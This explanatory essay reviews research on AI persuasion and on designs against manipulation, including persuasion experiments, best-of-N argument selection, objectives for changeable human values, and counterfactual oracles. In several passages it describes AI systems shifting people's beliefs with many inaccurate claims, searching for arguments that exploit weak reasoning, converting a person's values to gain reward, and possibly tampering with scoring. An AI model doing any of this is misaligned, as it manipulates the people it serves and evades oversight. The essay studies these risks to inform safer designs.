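*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each person of a stance on one of 707 political issues, and the person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points on average, compared with a control group. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

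The researchers also tested a method that resembles rehearsing on a simulated person. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind, generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models. It raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Tailoring arguments to individuals also had little effect in these experiments, since giving models information about the listener added only about 0.4 points.

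The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Choosing replies by predicted persuasion lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims may be a by-product, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

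A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. It covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in four preregistered experiments. The first three measured changes in political attitudes.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
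| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, both compared with a neutral conversation.

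Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. So a designer can't count on listeners to filter out falsehoods, but can weaken an AI's influence by limiting how much it says.

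Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is fairly reassuring about a single conversation, but when people consult an AI every day, its influence may not have time to fade.

In all these experiments, each person heard from one persuader and nobody argued the other side, so the results show how an AI can change opinions through its choice of claims and wording, without controlling the order of opposing arguments. They don't show that people would keep their new opinions after hearing a good reply, or that people who had weeks to reflect would be as easy to persuade.

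### Why a search finds the weak spots

A target can be nearly right and still be dangerous to optimize. Suppose one in 1,000 lists of arguments exploits a weakness in the person's reasoning and produces a confident yes for bad reasons. An AI that draws one list at random will almost never draw such a list, but an AI that tries 1,000 random lists and keeps the one with the highest predicted credence has a 63% chance of finding one. With 5,000 lists, the chance is over 99%. The AI doesn't need to know that the list exploits a weakness, because it selects only for predicted credence. Averaging the credence over every order of a list would not help if the list exploits the weakness in every order.

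This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a poor guide once people optimize for it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some gap between what developers want and what a trained system does is unavoidable, because developers can't state their aims exactly and training on limited data with limited computing power never fully achieves even the stated aim. Maier and colleagues conclude that strong optimization will probably turn such gaps into serious failures, and that nobody can tell beforehand at what point. The claim that the point is unpredictable is easier to accept than the claim that serious failures are likely, which depends on what the gap is like. If errors are small everywhere, a harder search can do only a little damage, but nobody has shown that the errors in human judgment are small everywhere.

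An AI with no stake in the verdict has no reason to search for a persuasive list. The danger therefore depends on what the AI's training rewards, and rewarding the right thing is difficult when the reward comes from a person whose judgment the AI can change.

### Objectives for people whose values can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In an ordinary model of decision-making, the AI tries to maximize its reward under a single function that scores each action. In their model, the person's state of mind can change, partly because of what the AI does, and each state of mind has its own reward function. The person can therefore judge the same action good today and bad next year.

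Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. Bob as he is now scores the first showing at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he would score each further showing at +100. If Bob scores each showing by his views at the time, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI maximizing that total should convert him. No course of action is best by the standards of both Bobs, and we can't tell from the mathematics alone which Bob to trust, since the same numbers could also fit a change that most people would welcome.

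Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | ignores every earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | can lock in early values, and may still reward influence |
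| Natural shifts reward | the person's as it would have developed without the AI | rules out help in improving on that development, and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | the person's now, ignoring the future | still rewards quick influence such as clickbait |
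| Privileged reward | one set of values chosen as correct | someone must choose it, and it may still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | every state of mind the person could reach | often permits only inaction |

The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. So does rewarding an AI when it argues for a conclusion and the person then agrees.

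Looking further ahead makes the real-time objective worse in many cases. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a person with two possible states of mind who can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change, because any reward lost in changing the person is temporary and the gain continues. Looking less far ahead isn't a general solution, because clickbait earns reward immediately and loses people's trust later.

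Fixing the values in advance doesn't remove the problem either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximizes reward by Derek's initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, which turns him into someone who rejects those values. The privileged objective, a category that includes Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, can fail in the same way. Although a fixed process of reflection keeps an AI from altering the answer, the AI may still change the person by acting on it.

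ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is close to a unanimity rule. The AI's behavior must be at least as good as inaction when judged from every state of mind the person could reach. Among the options that pass, the AI takes one that can't be improved for any state of mind without making it worse for another. The rule protects Bob, but only by having the AI do nothing.

These small invented cases show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the designer knows how people's values change and what counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

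### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The best-known reply avoids choosing between Bobs by making sure the AI gains nothing from the effects of its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle.

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that an automatic system will be able to measure later, and the AI gives an answer o.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody reads the answer, and the automatic system waits for the outcome and scores o by how close it came.
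3. Otherwise the AI gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule under which the best answer is the expected value of F. The AI maximizes its reward by predicting F for a world in which nobody sees the prediction, so nothing it writes can change that world through a reader. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a causal diagram, in which the actual world doesn't affect the AI's reward and the AI therefore has no incentive to influence it.

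Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network on the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If investors read a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would have been and 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when investors didn't read its predictions, but its predictions remained wrong when they did. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 once investors had read a prediction of 6.

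For reflective verdicts, a designer could seal the AI's prediction on a random 5% of questions, have the person deliberate without seeing it, and use a simple program to compare the prediction with the person's verdict. In the running example, if the order is random, the AI's best prediction is the average over orders, 0.552. It can't do better by announcing a yes and then persuading the person to agree. Even a contrarian, who rejects whatever the AI predicts, has a definite verdict when the prediction is sealed.

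Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes a world without the answer, which is the wrong world because the person who asked will read it. This is a serious problem for a founder who asks whether her company will succeed, since investors will react to the answer. It matters less for someone who wants to know what they would conclude unaided, because they are asking about the world without the answer.

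Heitzig would rather let answers influence people but remove the AI's choice of which answer to give. If announcing either a 10% or a 90% chance of success would make that figure correct, an AI that picks one is choosing the founder's chance of success. Heitzig's AI instead reports the smallest set of values that contains exactly the results that could follow if people adopted any part of it. For the company that would have earned 6, a prediction of 10.5 would come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. If investors treat a range much like a single figure within it, the rule gives the range from 6 to 10.5. This stops the AI from choosing a convenient number, but it gives the person a vaguer answer.

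Even when its answer is sealed, the AI can still shape the verdict if it writes the list of arguments that the person considers during an erasure. It scores higher by choosing lists that make people easy to predict, so someone else has to supply the list. The method also needs real outcomes to score predictions against, so it can't score a prediction of what someone would conclude after a century of idealized reflection. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world influenced by the second.

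Other difficulties concern the AI itself. A commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles* points out that the design doesn't reward manipulative answers, but it doesn't prevent them either. It also depends on the AI being unable to tamper with the scoring system. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds that training may produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question. Such a system might try to influence people even though its training never rewarded that.

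Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this last worry in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* with a design that extends the same idea to all of training. Their predictor learns from a fixed body of data, so the effects of its answers never feed back into its training. The data record most text as somebody's claim, not as fact, so the predictor learns to explain people's goals without adopting them. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would require coordinated errors across many questions, and nothing in the training favors that coordination.

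The proof covers only the predictor's own hidden aims, so people can still use its answers to steer a verdict. A campaign could ask an honest predictor what a voter would conclude after each of 5,000 lists of arguments, and then show the voter the most effective list. Every prediction would be accurate, and the predictor would gain nothing from the result. But the campaign would be steering the voter, and it would know much more about how the voter responds to arguments than it could have learned on its own.
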